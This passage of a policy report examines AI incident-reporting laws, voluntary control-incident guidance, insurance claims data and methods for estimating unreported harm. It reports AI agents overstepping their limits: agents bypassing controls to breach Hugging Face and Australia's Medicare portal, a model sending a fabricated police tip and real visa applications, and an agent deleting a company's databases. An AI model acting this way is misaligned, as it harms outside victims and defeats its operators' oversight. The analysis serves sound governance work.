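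Other answers in the survey suggest that respondents doubt how well they can see the problem. Of the 600, 63% said they couldn't see well enough how employees use AI tools, and 79% said AI made insider incidents slower and more complicated to investigate. The most common obstacle to detection, named by 46%, was legal, privacy or compliance limits on monitoring staff. Trellix sells products for detecting these incidents, so it has a reason to publish worrying figures but little reason to understate the detection time.

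A company that catches its agent's error within hours may still keep it private. If the agent damaged only the company's own files, there may be no outside victim to notify. A company that restores a deleted folder from a backup the same afternoon has little reason to tell anyone, and the case would never appear in Manifold's ledger. Hugging Face, by contrast, had customers who needed to know about the break-in, and Anthropic was under pressure to match what OpenAI had disclosed.

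## Reporting rules for AI agents and what triggers them

OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed most of their 2026 incidents without a clear legal duty. NHTSA orders robotaxi operators to report crashes, but no federal agency has a comparable order for AI agents. Merken and Scarcella (2026), in *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, found that US law does not broadly require developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm. California and the European Union have incident rules written for AI, New York and Illinois will have them from the start of 2027, and Australia plans to introduce one. Most of these rules apply only after a severe outcome such as a death, and an agent's hard-to-notice errors rarely cause one that anyone recognises.

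### Who must report, and when

| Rule | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | developers of the largest models | a "critical safety incident", which usually involves death, injury or catastrophic harm | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | state Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour report, an appropriate authority |
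| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | developers of the largest models | the same definition | 72 hours | the state |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | providers of the systems | a "serious incident" | 2, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm | national regulators |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | developers of the most powerful models | a "serious incident" | without undue delay | the EU's AI Office |
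| White House demand, October 2026 | AI developers | incidents involving their models | immediately | federal officials |
| Australia, planned | AI companies | breaches or other harms caused by AI | not yet set | the government |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026). Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, quote the statute's definition of a critical safety incident, which includes four kinds of event:

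- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
- a model deceives its developer to defeat controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

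Under California's SB 53, only deception can be reportable before anyone suffers harm. A California Assembly committee analysis lists amendments that narrowed some categories of reportable incidents to events that result in harm and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. At NHTSA's maximum daily rate, a company that failed to report a crash would owe more than $1 million by the 36th day. SB 53's fines apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, and private citizens cannot sue over a missed report.

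According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, the reports are exempt from public-records requests, and the state will publish only an anonymised annual summary. NHTSA, by contrast, publishes individual crash reports every month.

New York's legislators first tied reporting to at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, but the final act uses California's definition. New York and Illinois both shorten the deadline to 72 hours, according to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026).

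The EU's definition of a serious incident is wider. It includes death, serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, and breaches of EU law protecting fundamental rights. The last category could cover some diffuse harm, such as screening software unlawfully rejecting thousands of job applicants, even if no single rejection looks dramatic. Providers of high-risk systems, which include such software, have two days to report a disruption of critical infrastructure, ten days to report a death and 15 days to report anything else. Under Article 73 of the act, these periods start when the provider, or in some cases the company using the system, becomes aware of the incident.

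The White House's Super Intelligence Force, a task force set up in October 2026, said that developers "must immediately disclose" incidents involving their models. It made the demand after Anthropic revealed that one of its models had sent visa applications to the State Department. Days later the task force put Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, in charge of designing a process for these reports, as Hoefer recounts. No statute backs the demand, so its legal force is doubtful.

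Some general laws already apply to AI companies. Public companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material to investors. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. An agent that enters a server but reads no personal records may trigger neither rule. A company also cannot assess a breach it never learns about.

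Australia's plans followed a rapid review of the OpenAI agent's intrusion into the country's Medicare statistics portal. In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* describes mandatory reporting within a fixed time, a new regulator and possible criminal penalties. UA.News' *Australia to consider mandatory reporting of AI incidents*, relaying The Guardian, reports only that the government will consider mandatory reporting. On either account, companies do not yet have a reporting deadline. The scheme could cover improper behaviour by a model as well as cyber incidents involving autonomous agents, which would make it broader than California's.

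### The Hugging Face breach

California officials said the July break-in at Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Mission Local). The agents injured nobody, which rules out two of the law's four categories of reportable incidents, and the damage fell far short of a catastrophe.

The deception category comes closest, because OpenAI said its agents had bypassed internal controls and reached the open internet. KQED, a San Francisco public broadcaster, reports that the law expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. That is arguable, because the wording Sidhu and colleagues quote excludes tests designed to elicit deception of the developer, and OpenAI had designed its test to elicit hacking. Even if the exclusion did not apply, a prosecutor would have to show that the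 agents deceived OpenAI and that the deception materially increased catastrophic risk.

OpenAI reported the breach to the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. Fischer and Presta point out, however, that it is unclear whether OpenAI had to report at all. The breach did not kill or injure anyone or disrupt critical infrastructure, and it arguably caused no serious harm to property or violation of fundamental rights. Guidance from the European Commission counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but it is not binding.

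SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face incident. According to Mission Local, it also did not cover the later incidents at Anthropic and Meta or the agents' takeover of a German website. Fischer and Presta conclude that no breakout so far has clearly met the definition shared by California, New York and Illinois.

Governor Gavin Newsom's office told Mission Local that SB 53 was designed to be updated as threats change. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, says Newsom should have signed his earlier, stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have required outside auditors. An auditor might have found some of these incidents sooner if the audit had included reading transcripts, rather than only checking that the company had followed its own procedures.

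### When the clock starts

OpenAI had documented the Medicare intrusion by 12 August but did not report it to the Australian agency until 10 September. If California's definition had covered the intrusion, a 15-day deadline would have brought the warning forward by at least 14 days, to 27 August or earlier, and a 72-hour deadline by at least 26 days, to 15 August or earlier. Neither deadline would have sped up the discovery of the intrusion.

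Anthropic told the Philadelphia police about the false tip nine days after finding it, so California's longer deadline would have made no difference. Under a 72-hour rule, the police would have been told six days sooner.

A company also has some control over what counts as discovery. An engineer may see a suspicious transcript weeks before anyone confirms what happened and decides that it meets the legal definition. OpenAI later apologised for its handling of the Australian case and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings instead of waiting to finish its internal investigation. A rule that starts the clock at a reasonable suspicion would give companies less reason to wait but would also cause some false alarms.

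It still could not trigger a reporting deadline for an error nobody suspects. In August 2026, OpenAI proposed a partial remedy. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants SB 53 to require developers to monitor frontier models during training and evaluation for conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and compromise its confidential information. Consumer Reports wanted a similar duty for carmakers.

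OpenAI's wording would cover the Hugging Face attack and probably the Medicare intrusion, but not the false police tip, since the model used a public form and took no information. It also applies only to training and evaluation, so it would not require a report when an agent enters a wrong account number in a customer's supplier ledger.

Employees could tell the state about incidents their company has not reported. SB 53 protects certain employees from retaliation if they disclose information about catastrophic risks, but legislators removed contractors from these protections. Outside firms sometimes build and run tests for AI companies, as Irregular did for Anthropic, so contractors may be among the few people who see an incident.

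### Control incidents and near misses

Three US agencies issued joint voluntary guidance on 16 October 2026: CISA, which handles civilian cybersecurity, the National Security Agency (NSA), and NIST, the national standards institute. Its threshold is much lower than that of any of these laws. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the developer. The guidance uses the term "super intelligence control incident" because the Trump administration refers to AI as super intelligence.

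National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the significant uninstructed actions in a control incident can breach the operator's implicit policies, controls or security measures as well as explicit ones. The AI system is the source of a control incident, while a conventional cybersecurity incident targets a computer system or its information. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computer systems. The agencies also give examples outside computer security, including unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised messages to outsiders.

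The word "implicit" matters in the Philadelphia case. Anthropic's instructions did not forbid the model from submitting forms, but a reasonable operator would hardly want it to invent a witness statement and send it to the police. The agencies list unauthorised messages among their examples, so the tip is probably a control incident, provided that one false message counts as significant. The visa applications are a clearer case because Anthropic had told the model to complete a practice copy of the government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form and submitted it.

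The guidance does not count an agent's actions as uninstructed if an adversary directed them. If an agent obeys commands hidden in an email, for example, the attacker's text counts as an instruction. Hoefer defends this distinction because an attack and an agent's own departure from its task are different kinds of failure. They may need different repairs, but the person whose money is missing sees the same wrong payment in both cases. The company may not know which kind of failure occurred until it investigates, so it would be better to report first and classify later.

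The definition probably does not cover ordinary mistakes either. The agent that put the wrong account number in the ledger did its assigned job badly, but it crossed no boundary and so compromised no control. A company could follow the guidance carefully without having to report the errors that cause much of the unnoticed harm from agents.

A control near miss is an event that did not become an incident but created a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. Hoefer argues that near misses can show what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident shows a single failure. Some near misses are easier to define for agents than for robotaxis. If a network filter blocks an agent's request to a forbidden server, the blocked request leaves a record, and nobody has to judge how close the agent came to an incident.

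Under the guidance, which is not legally binding, developers should share details of control incidents and near misses with NIST and the NSA and, where appropriate, tell the public as early as feasible. They should also meet any legal duties to report to CISA, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents. In TechRadar's opinion piece *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an executive at the security company Mitiga objects that none of the victims he lists was training or evaluating such agents when an agent reached it. He counts roughly 30 accounts of unauthorised agent actions that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed between July and October. He puts the likely number above 80, although that is his own tally and his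 company works in security. His objection is fair, since the guidance has little to help a police department or a small software firm recognise that an agent has reached its systems.

MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* describes a plan to revise NIST's general guide to incident response. One part would cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI, and a possible second part would cover misuse, malfunction and unintended actions. Malfunction could include the ledger error that the control-incident definition misses.

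### Proposals for a wider net

*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 brief by Zaheed Kara of the AI governance think tank GovAI, notes that existing rules did not bring the summer's incidents to light. It recommends that lawmakers require companies to report near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use of their models. Both changes would help with cases like Hugging Face.

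Other recommendations cover what happens after a report. Independent investigators would examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. Developers would have to preserve specified data, plan repairs and show that they had made them, and regulators would share the lessons with the whole industry. The EU requires neither an outside investigation nor routine sharing of lessons, so competitors may repeat a company's mistake even if the company reported it promptly.

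Kara also calls for more reliable attribution of agents, which could help victims who notice something odd. If each agent had carried a verifiable mark identifying its operator, the German wiki's administrator could have complained in June. The list does not include a general duty to search for incidents, so OpenAI's monitoring proposal would be a useful addition.

Widening the rules raises harder questions of definition. Sidhu and colleagues ask when a near miss becomes an incident, whether repeated failures count as one incident or many, and how to count harm from one model that affects many people. How the harm is counted could determine whether anyone reports the agent that takes one dollar from each of 10,000 customers. None of the losses is serious if counted separately, and even a single $10,000 loss might not qualify as "serious harm to property" under the EU's rules.

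Sidhu and colleagues also ask how companies should share responsibility for monitoring when the evidence is spread among them, and how to collect enough user data without invading privacy. Lower thresholds would give authorities more reports to read, and a regulator that receives thousands of trivial reports a week may miss the important one. But small harms can look insignificant until someone adds them up. One compromise would be to require immediate reports of severe events and periodic totals for minor ones, much as NHTSA separates its five-day and monthly reports.

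Even good monitoring will miss some incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents. They conclude that some diffuse harms may be discovered only through the people affected. The European Commission's draft reporting form covers the impact on users, while the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, asks about a wider range of people. The difference matters because the Philadelphia police and the utility company whose billing records leaked online were not users of the agents that affected them.

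### Reports as evidence against the reporter

A candid report states what failed, when the company found out, what its engineers knew and which safeguards fell short. Hoefer points out that a plaintiff or prosecutor would want to prove the same things. A company's lawyers may therefore prefer a short or late report.

Deadlines that run from discovery add to the problem. A company that reads its transcripts thoroughly may acquire a duty to report and a written record of its own failures, while a competitor that does not look acquires neither. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, make the related criticism that New York's RAISE Act gives some actors an incentive to avoid reporting. They recommend making reports less burdensome to file and setting strong standards for documenting and minimising conflicts of interest.

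The usual response is a safe harbour, a rule that shields a company from some legal consequences if it meets conditions such as reporting promptly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* suggests protecting companies from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. It also describes an arrangement in which developers pay a deposit and get it back gradually as they participate in good faith. GovAI recommends piloting safe harbours, and Australia expects to give companies that report on time some protection from penalties.

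The Federal Aviation Administration regulates airlines, but NASA runs the voluntary Aviation Safety Reporting System and can guarantee anonymity and offer some protection from liability. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* calls this the gold standard for voluntary reporting. It also finds that one system rarely serves both learning and accountability well, because the threat of a fine discourages the openness that learning requires. It suggests that governments may need a separate system for each purpose.

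Anonymous reporting would protect AI companies less than it protects pilots, because there are many thousands of pilots but only a handful of companies that train the largest AI models. If an agent entered a government health portal and the government also noticed, an anonymous report of the incident would not stay anonymous for long.

Safe harbours can also protect companies at their victims' expense. Lawmakers could bar courts from using a company's report against it but let victims prove their case with other evidence. That works after a robotaxi crash, which usually leaves witnesses and police records. After a silent failure by an agent, the developer may hold nearly all the evidence, so the same rule could leave the victim unable to prove the case. Reducing regulators' fines for companies that report, without limiting compensation claims, seems better. The protection should also lapse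 if the company omits something important, as Cruise did when its crash reports left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

### Companies and models outside the rules

The US state laws focus on companies that train very large models. A manufacturer that only uses an agent to pay suppliers does not train models, so SB 53 does not require it to report the agent's mistakes. If the agent exposes personal information, state breach laws may apply, as they would to any company. If it only sends money to the wrong place, the manufacturer can correct the payment without telling anyone else. The EU's rules for high-risk systems also cover some companies that use AI, but an ordinary bookkeeping agent would probably not count as high-risk.

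The training threshold also excludes smaller models, no matter how much freedom users give them. In *California SB 53* (2025), legislators acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, might one day pose significant catastrophic risk and need further legislation. Matias and Zhang argue that rules based on computing power cannot account for agents. They would judge risk by how autonomously a system acts, where people use it and which tools it can operate. They write that by early 2026, people had deployed and downloaded hundreds of thousands of agent tools, and half of the downloaded agents were designed for unconstrained environments.

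Open models create a different gap because anyone can download their weights and run them on a local computer, where the developer sees none of what they do. In June 2026, University of Toronto researchers showed that publicly available models running locally could power a computer worm that adapts its strategy as it spreads. Requiring the original developer to report such an incident would achieve little, since the developer would probably learn of it from the news.

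Matias and Zhang want reporting to extend along the whole supply chain, from the developer to the company that deploys the agent. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* finds a precedent in pesticides, which also pass through many hands and can harm people who never bought them. Farm workers, doctors, laboratories, poison control centres and state governments take part in reporting pesticide incidents. SB 53 takes a small step in this direction with a hotline for the public to report incidents to the state. But while a doctor can examine a poisoned farm worker's symptoms, a supplier with an unpaid invoice has little reason to suspect an AI agent, and even less to call a hotline.

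## Insurance claims as a source of incident data

People who would never call a government hotline will often file a claim with a company or its insurer to recover their money. If a robotaxi scrapes a parked car, for example, the owner can work out whose vehicle did it and send in a repair estimate. A claims adjuster at the insurer then records the date, place and type of loss, looks at photographs or video, decides who was at fault and agrees on a payment. This gives the insurer its own file on the incident, separate from the operator's and the regulator's. The insurer has a reason to get the details right because it uses them to set next year's premium.

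The operator also has a reason to cooperate, since a company that hides an accident from its insurer may have to pay for it alone. But the insurer hears only about losses for which somebody wants compensation, and outsiders normally learn what is in its files only when the two companies choose to publish.

### Waymo's liability claims

Waymo and Swiss Re, a reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), have published two studies that count third-party liability claims, which other people bring against the operator for injuries or damaged property. Waymo (2024) treats these claims as a proxy for collisions in which a Waymo car was at fault. The human baseline comes from Swiss Re's records of private cars insured in the areas where Waymo operates.

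| | 2023 study | December 2024 study |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 3.8 million | 25.3 million |
| Human baseline | over 600,000 claims, 125 billion miles | over 500,000 claims, 200 billion miles |
| Property damage claims per mile | 76% fewer | 88% fewer |
| Bodily injury claims per mile | 100% fewer | 92% fewer |

Insurance Journal (2023) reported the first set of results. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) gives Waymo's property damage rate as 0.78 claims per million miles, compared with 3.26 for human drivers. Over 3.8 million miles, that is about three claims for Waymo and 12 for human drivers. If we treat the human rate as exact, a standard 95% interval for a count of three puts the true reduction between about 30% and 95%. The reported 100% reduction in injury claims is also less certain than it sounds, because a car with a true rate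 of 0.8 injury claims per million miles would still have none in 3.8 million miles about 5% of the time.

The second study covered more miles, so its interval is narrower. At the first study's human rate, an 88% reduction over 25.3 million miles would leave about ten property damage claims, and the same calculation gives an interval of roughly 78% to 94%. This interval is approximate because the second study covered more cities and had its own baseline. The second study also compared Waymo with newer human-driven cars with modern driver assistance, and found that Waymo had 86% fewer property damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) reports that the differences from both groups of human drivers were statistically significant.

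*Initial Indications* objects that the first study's estimate of how far the insured people drove each year may be wrong. This matters, but people would have had to drive about four times as far as Swiss Re estimated to bring the human rate down to Waymo's.

The results are also getting old. Waymo passed 200 million driverless miles in February 2026. The December 2024 study, the latest claims comparison that *Credibility-Weighted Pricing* discusses, covers about an eighth of that distance. It also predates Waymo's public freeway service, so it contains no evidence about the freeway driving that California has since banned.

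### Crashes that claims catch and miss

Insurance claims data include many crashes that the police never hear about. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) cites an estimate that over half of US crashes in 2019, and about a third of those with injuries, went unreported to the police. A driver with a bent bumper may see no point in calling the police but still want the other side to pay for the repair.

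Claims also separate crashes by fault, which the federal crash counts do not. Teoh and colleagues read company reports of 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that a reasonable person would or might have called the police in only 22% of them. Waymo's driverless cars had a rate of such crashes 68% below that of human drivers in the same areas. They rear-ended other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did, but were rear-ended only 40% less often. An operator usually has to pay when its car rear-ends another, and the other driver usually pays when the robotaxi is rear-ended. That probably explains much of why the claims studies show larger reductions than 68%.

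Counting only claims for which the operator is liable misses some incidents. After the September crash in Atlanta, in which a car ran into a waiting robotaxi, any claim would normally have gone to the other driver's insurer. A similar crash caused by a robotaxi braking for no good reason may also go uncounted. Driving past a school bus or into a closed lane without hitting anything produces no claim. Injury claims can also arrive long after a crash, so a study that does not allow for late claims will make recent driving look safer than it was.

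Swiss Re also has an interest in the results, since a reinsurer stands to gain if robotaxi fleets grow and need cover. Waymo supplied the robotaxi claims, Swiss Re supplied the claims for human drivers, and the two companies published together. That doesn't make the results wrong, and Teoh and colleagues, who work for an institute that insurers fund, reached the same general conclusion from federal crash reports. But outsiders cannot check the claim files to see how the companies handled disputed cases.

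### Which policy covers an agent's mistake

In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the live databases and backups of the company PocketOS in nine seconds, leaving only a three-month-old copy. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026), an opinion piece, points out that cyber policies assume an intruder. The PocketOS agent used valid credentials, so such a policy may not have covered the loss, even though the loss was obvious.

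Companies buy several kinds of insurance that might cover an agent's error, and each has a similar difficulty.

| Policy | What it usually covers | Difficulty with an agent's error |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | losses from a security event, such as unauthorised access | the company gave the agent its access |
| Professional liability | a client's loss from the firm's mistake | the victim may not be a client |
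| Crime | theft and fraud | nobody meant to steal anything |
| General liability | bodily injury, property damage, and wrongs such as defamation | a wrong record often causes only a financial loss |

In the manufacturer's case, an agent entered the wrong account number and a $4,200 payment went to the wrong firm. No intruder, thief or injured person was involved, and the supplier was not the manufacturer's client. The loss was probably also less than the manufacturer's retention, the part of each loss that a policyholder bears. The manufacturer would most likely ask for the money back and never contact an insurer.

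If the loss is larger, the parties may argue about who caused it. *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply* (Rosanes, 2026) describes how a business might blame the developer, who might reply that the business configured the agent badly or gave it too much access. Several insurers may then each have part of the information about the incident.

A claim is easiest to bring when the harm falls on one victim and the system that caused it is named. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, is suing Google for at least $110 million because an AI-generated search summary described a state lawsuit against it that did not exist. Many people could have read the summary, but the loss fell on one company, whose customers cancelled contracts. AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that, according to the complaint, the company lost $25 million in sales in 2024. If an agent instead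 takes one dollar from each of 10,000 customers, an insurer is unlikely to hear about it unless a lawyer combines their losses into one case.

### Why the record is thin

The victim has to notice a loss before anyone can file a claim, and someone then has to identify the agent as its cause. Erin Kenneally, whose company DLTASKOP aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, told Hinton (2026), in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading*, that people underestimate how hard it is to identify the cause because AI is so embedded in other systems. Even when everyone agrees that an agent was responsible, the insurer has to record that in a searchable form. An adjuster may file the case under "payment error" or "data breach", which describes the loss accurately but doesn't show whether an agent or a clerk caused it. Without a separate field for AI, the insurer would have to reread its files to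 count such cases.

The available numbers are weak. Rosanes reports a 2026 survey by the insurance broker Gallagher in which one in five insurance professionals said their customers had already had losses linked to AI. That figure counts professionals rather than losses, and "linked to AI" can include fraud by criminals who used it. Infosecurity Magazine cites an FBI total of $893 million in reported US losses from AI-enabled fraud, but these losses were also caused by criminals, and victims usually discover fraud eventually.

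Kenneally examined 357 AI incidents, reported between about April 2025 and March 2026, from public sources such as the AI Incident Database. She asked whether a standard security measure, such as a second login step or timely software updates, would have reduced the harm. For 329 of the incidents (92%), she found none that would have helped, and for the other 28, such measures would have helped only partly. This is evidence that conventional cyber insurance questionnaires fit AI badly. But her collection, like Manifold's ledger, omits losses that nobody noticed or published.

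Insurers could still notice patterns that a single business would miss. Suppose 300 small businesses use the same model for bookkeeping, and an update makes it misread a common invoice format. Each business sees one odd error, but an insurer that covers all 300 might see a cluster. The insurer would need to record which model each customer used, and each business would have to lose enough to make a claim.

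### Exclusions for AI

Until recently, insurers covered many AI losses by default because their policies did not mention AI, which the industry calls "silent" cover. The law firm Fenwick cites cyber policies that could cover a data breach involving an AI system and technology liability policies that could cover software failures. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a 2026 study by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), estimated that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may be in conventional policies, according to Rosanes. AIUC certifies and insures agents, so it benefits if insurers worry about this exposure.

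Since January 2026, US insurers have been able to add three standard generative AI exclusions to general liability policies. They were written by the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts much of the industry's standard wording. According to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, the broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, which includes defamation, and the third applies to product liability policies. ISO defines generative AI as a trained system that can create content or responses, including code, which would describe most current agents.

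The "absolute" exclusion goes much further. *AI and Policy Wordings* (Hopkins, 2026), a law firm's presentation to insurers at Lloyd's of London, reproduces one that excludes claims arising from any actual or alleged use of AI "by any person or entity". It would apply even when a company failed to detect AI content made by someone else. It also excludes claims arising from a demand that the company investigate or monitor its AI, which a regulator might demand after an incident.

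It is harder to measure how much insurers use these exclusions than to establish that they exist. Hinton cites a count of 2,369 generative AI exclusion records in force across 49 states by mid-2026, but Kenneally warns that an insurer can file an exclusion without applying it. AIG told a state regulator that it had no immediate plans to use the one it had requested, according to AI Central. In cyber insurance, executives told Reuters that most insurers were clarifying their existing wording rather than excluding AI (*As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*, Claims Journal, 2026). By November, though, Lucas (2026) reported in *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* that exclusions were spreading through general and professional liability policies and that most policyholders had not checked.

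If a policy excludes losses caused by AI agents, a company whose agent made a costly mistake has a reason to describe it as a clerical error or not report it at all. The insurer has a reason to find out whether an agent was involved, since that might let it refuse to pay, so it might investigate more carefully than it would under a policy that doesn't mention AI. But a refused claim may never enter the insurer's loss statistics, and the customer has little reason to publicise it.

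Some insurers are also discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model causes losses at many organisations at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a $400 million or $500 million loss at one company, but not thousands of simultaneous claims from a single faulty model. Such an exclusion would remove the claims that could best show insurers that a widely used model had gone wrong.

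### Policies written for AI

A few firms sell the AI coverage that other insurers are removing, and Newsmax's *Who Covers AI Business Blunders?* (2026) describes several. Armilla, a specialist insurer, tests a customer's models for weaknesses and compares its risk management with international standards before agreeing to a policy. It won't cover anything involving medical diagnosis or mental health. Munich Re covers companies that build models and companies that use them. The broker Founder Shield includes AI malfunctions in professional services policies and, for an extra charge, will extend them to mistakes such as an AI system ordering too much stock.

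AIUC, which launched publicly in July 2025 with $15 million in funding, sells insurance for AI agents alongside a standard called AIUC-1. According to Fortune (2025), independent auditors try to make an agent leak data, invent facts or act dangerously, and the price of the policy depends on how well the agent does. ElevenLabs, a voice-AI company, obtained a policy on this basis in February 2026. AgentInsured, the website of a firm that hopes to sell similar cover in Europe, says the audit involves more than 5,000 simulated attacks and calls the policy the first of its kind.

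Testudo, which planned to launch at Lloyd's at the end of 2025, covers businesses that build other companies' generative AI into their operations. Its policy includes defamation, injuries, property damage, accidental disclosure of protected information, and financial losses caused by AI errors. It does not yet cover most AI developers.

Infosecurity Magazine warns that a cyber policy with a $5 million limit might pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Deloitte projects that AI insurance premiums could reach $4.8 billion a year by 2032, which is about a third of the size of the cyber insurance market in 2025 (nearly $15 billion).

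The published descriptions of these products give triggers and limits but no claim counts or payouts. According to Claims Journal, agent risks are hard to price partly because there are few past claims. Waymo could show an 88% reduction because Swiss Re had hundreds of thousands of human claims and the corresponding mileage. Nobody has published a comparable record of how many times per thousand invoices bookkeepers or agents lose a client's money.

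### Harm found years later

Most liability insurance is either occurrence or claims-made. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens while the policy is in force, even if the victim claims years later. A claims-made policy covers claims that arrive while it is in force, usually only if the mistake happened after a fixed "retroactive date". General liability policies are commonly occurrence policies, while professional and cyber policies are usually claims-made. Testudo's AI policy is also claims-made.

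Suppose that in 2026 an AI agent at a pension administrator records the wrong start date for an employee, and she discovers the error when she retires in 2031. With occurrence cover, her claim would fall under the 2026 policy. The administrator would have to show that the mistake happened in 2026, which may be hard if it has deleted the agent's logs.

With claims-made cover, the 2031 policy applies, not the 2026 one. If the insurer added an AI exclusion at a renewal in 2028, the administrator has no cover for an error that its insurer would have covered in 2026. It also has no cover if it changed insurers and the new policy has a retroactive date of 2029. Companies can buy extra time to report claims after a policy ends, but only for a set period, and few would expect to need five years.

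The choice between claims-made and occurrence cover also affects what insurers learn. The company that insured the administrator in 2026 on a claims-made basis may never hear of the pension error and so record 2026 as a good year. Under occurrence cover, the claim eventually counts against the year of the mistake. Insurers that sell occurrence cover must set money aside for losses nobody has reported yet, and they estimate the amount from how late past claims arrived.

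Claims-made policies often let a customer notify the insurer of a problem that might lead to a claim, and any later claim from that problem is treated as if it had been made on the day of the notice. This gives the company a financial reason to look for its agents' mistakes before the policy expires. Robotaxi operators rarely face this situation, because a collision has an obvious date.

### Logs and audits as a condition of cover

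Insurers can push for better records without waiting for a legislature, by refusing to cover a company that keeps no log of its agents' actions or by charging it more. AIUC compares its pricing to the discounts drivers get for airbags and anti-lock brakes. Some insurers already ask for evidence before they sell a policy, as Armilla's tests and the AIUC-1 audit show.

Most insurers do not require customers to keep logs. Hopkins suggests questions that insurers could put to applicants, including who checks the AI's output, what training staff receive and whether clients have agreed to the use of their data. These are useful, but none is about whether the applicant keeps logs. Testudo advertises that its policy involves no "invasive, time-consuming audits". An insurer that insists on logs may lose customers to one that doesn't, at least until it can show that customers with logs cost less to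 insure, which requires claims data it doesn't yet have.

Customers may not know what their insurer expects. Chubb, a large insurer, advises brokers to ask whether the controls that insurers expect are implicit conditions of cover. If they are, a company might discover after a loss that it should have kept records. A written logging requirement would be fairer and produce better evidence.

Tests before sale also provide narrower evidence than logs do, because an agent that passes 5,000 simulated attacks in February may have a new model, new tools and new permissions by November. If AIUC's estimate of 90% is roughly right, the policies that come with audits cover only a small part of the risk. For the rest, a cheap first step would be for insurers to ask on their ordinary claim forms whether an AI agent took the action that caused the loss, and which model it used.

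## Estimating how often harm occurs when reports are late or missing

Even if every insurer asked on its claim forms whether an AI agent had caused the loss, the number of claims wouldn't show how often agents cause harm. It would also depend on how much work agents do, how many victims notice the harm, and how long they take to claim. Crash reports, incident databases and companies' own reviews have the same problem. Epidemiologists, actuaries and ecologists have worked on it for decades, and some of their methods can help with AI agents.

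### Four factors in every count

The number of harmful events that people have reported by a given date is the product of four factors:

*reports so far = exposure × harm rate × share ever noticed × share already reported*

Exposure is the amount of activity that could have produced harm, such as miles driven or tasks done. The harm rate is the number of harmful events per unit of exposure. The share ever noticed is the fraction of those events that somebody will eventually recognise and report. The share already reported is the fraction of these noticed events whose reports have arrived by the date of the count.

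Suppose two companies each run 10 million tasks with AI agents. At the first company, one task in 10,000 causes harm, which makes 1,000 harmful events. Customers will eventually notice and report 5% of them, or 50, and 60% of those reports have arrived, so the company has 30. At the second company, one task in 100,000 causes harm, which makes 100 harmful events. Customers will eventually report half of them, also 50, and 60% of those reports have arrived, so this company has 30 too. The first company's agents cause harm ten times as often, but nobody could tell that from the reports alone.

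If the reports are genuine, thirty in 10 million tasks mean at least three harmful events per million. Setting a maximum requires knowing how many events go unreported. If there are no reports in 10 million tasks, a common rule of thumb gives a 95% upper limit of three divided by the number of tasks, or 0.3 per million. That limit applies only to reported harm. If people report only 1% of harmful events, the limit on actual harm is 100 times higher, at 30 per million.

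Because the factors multiply, a change in detection can look like a change in safety. If the first company's customers start checking the agents' work and notice 10% of the errors instead of 5%, the company's reports will double even though its agents are no worse.

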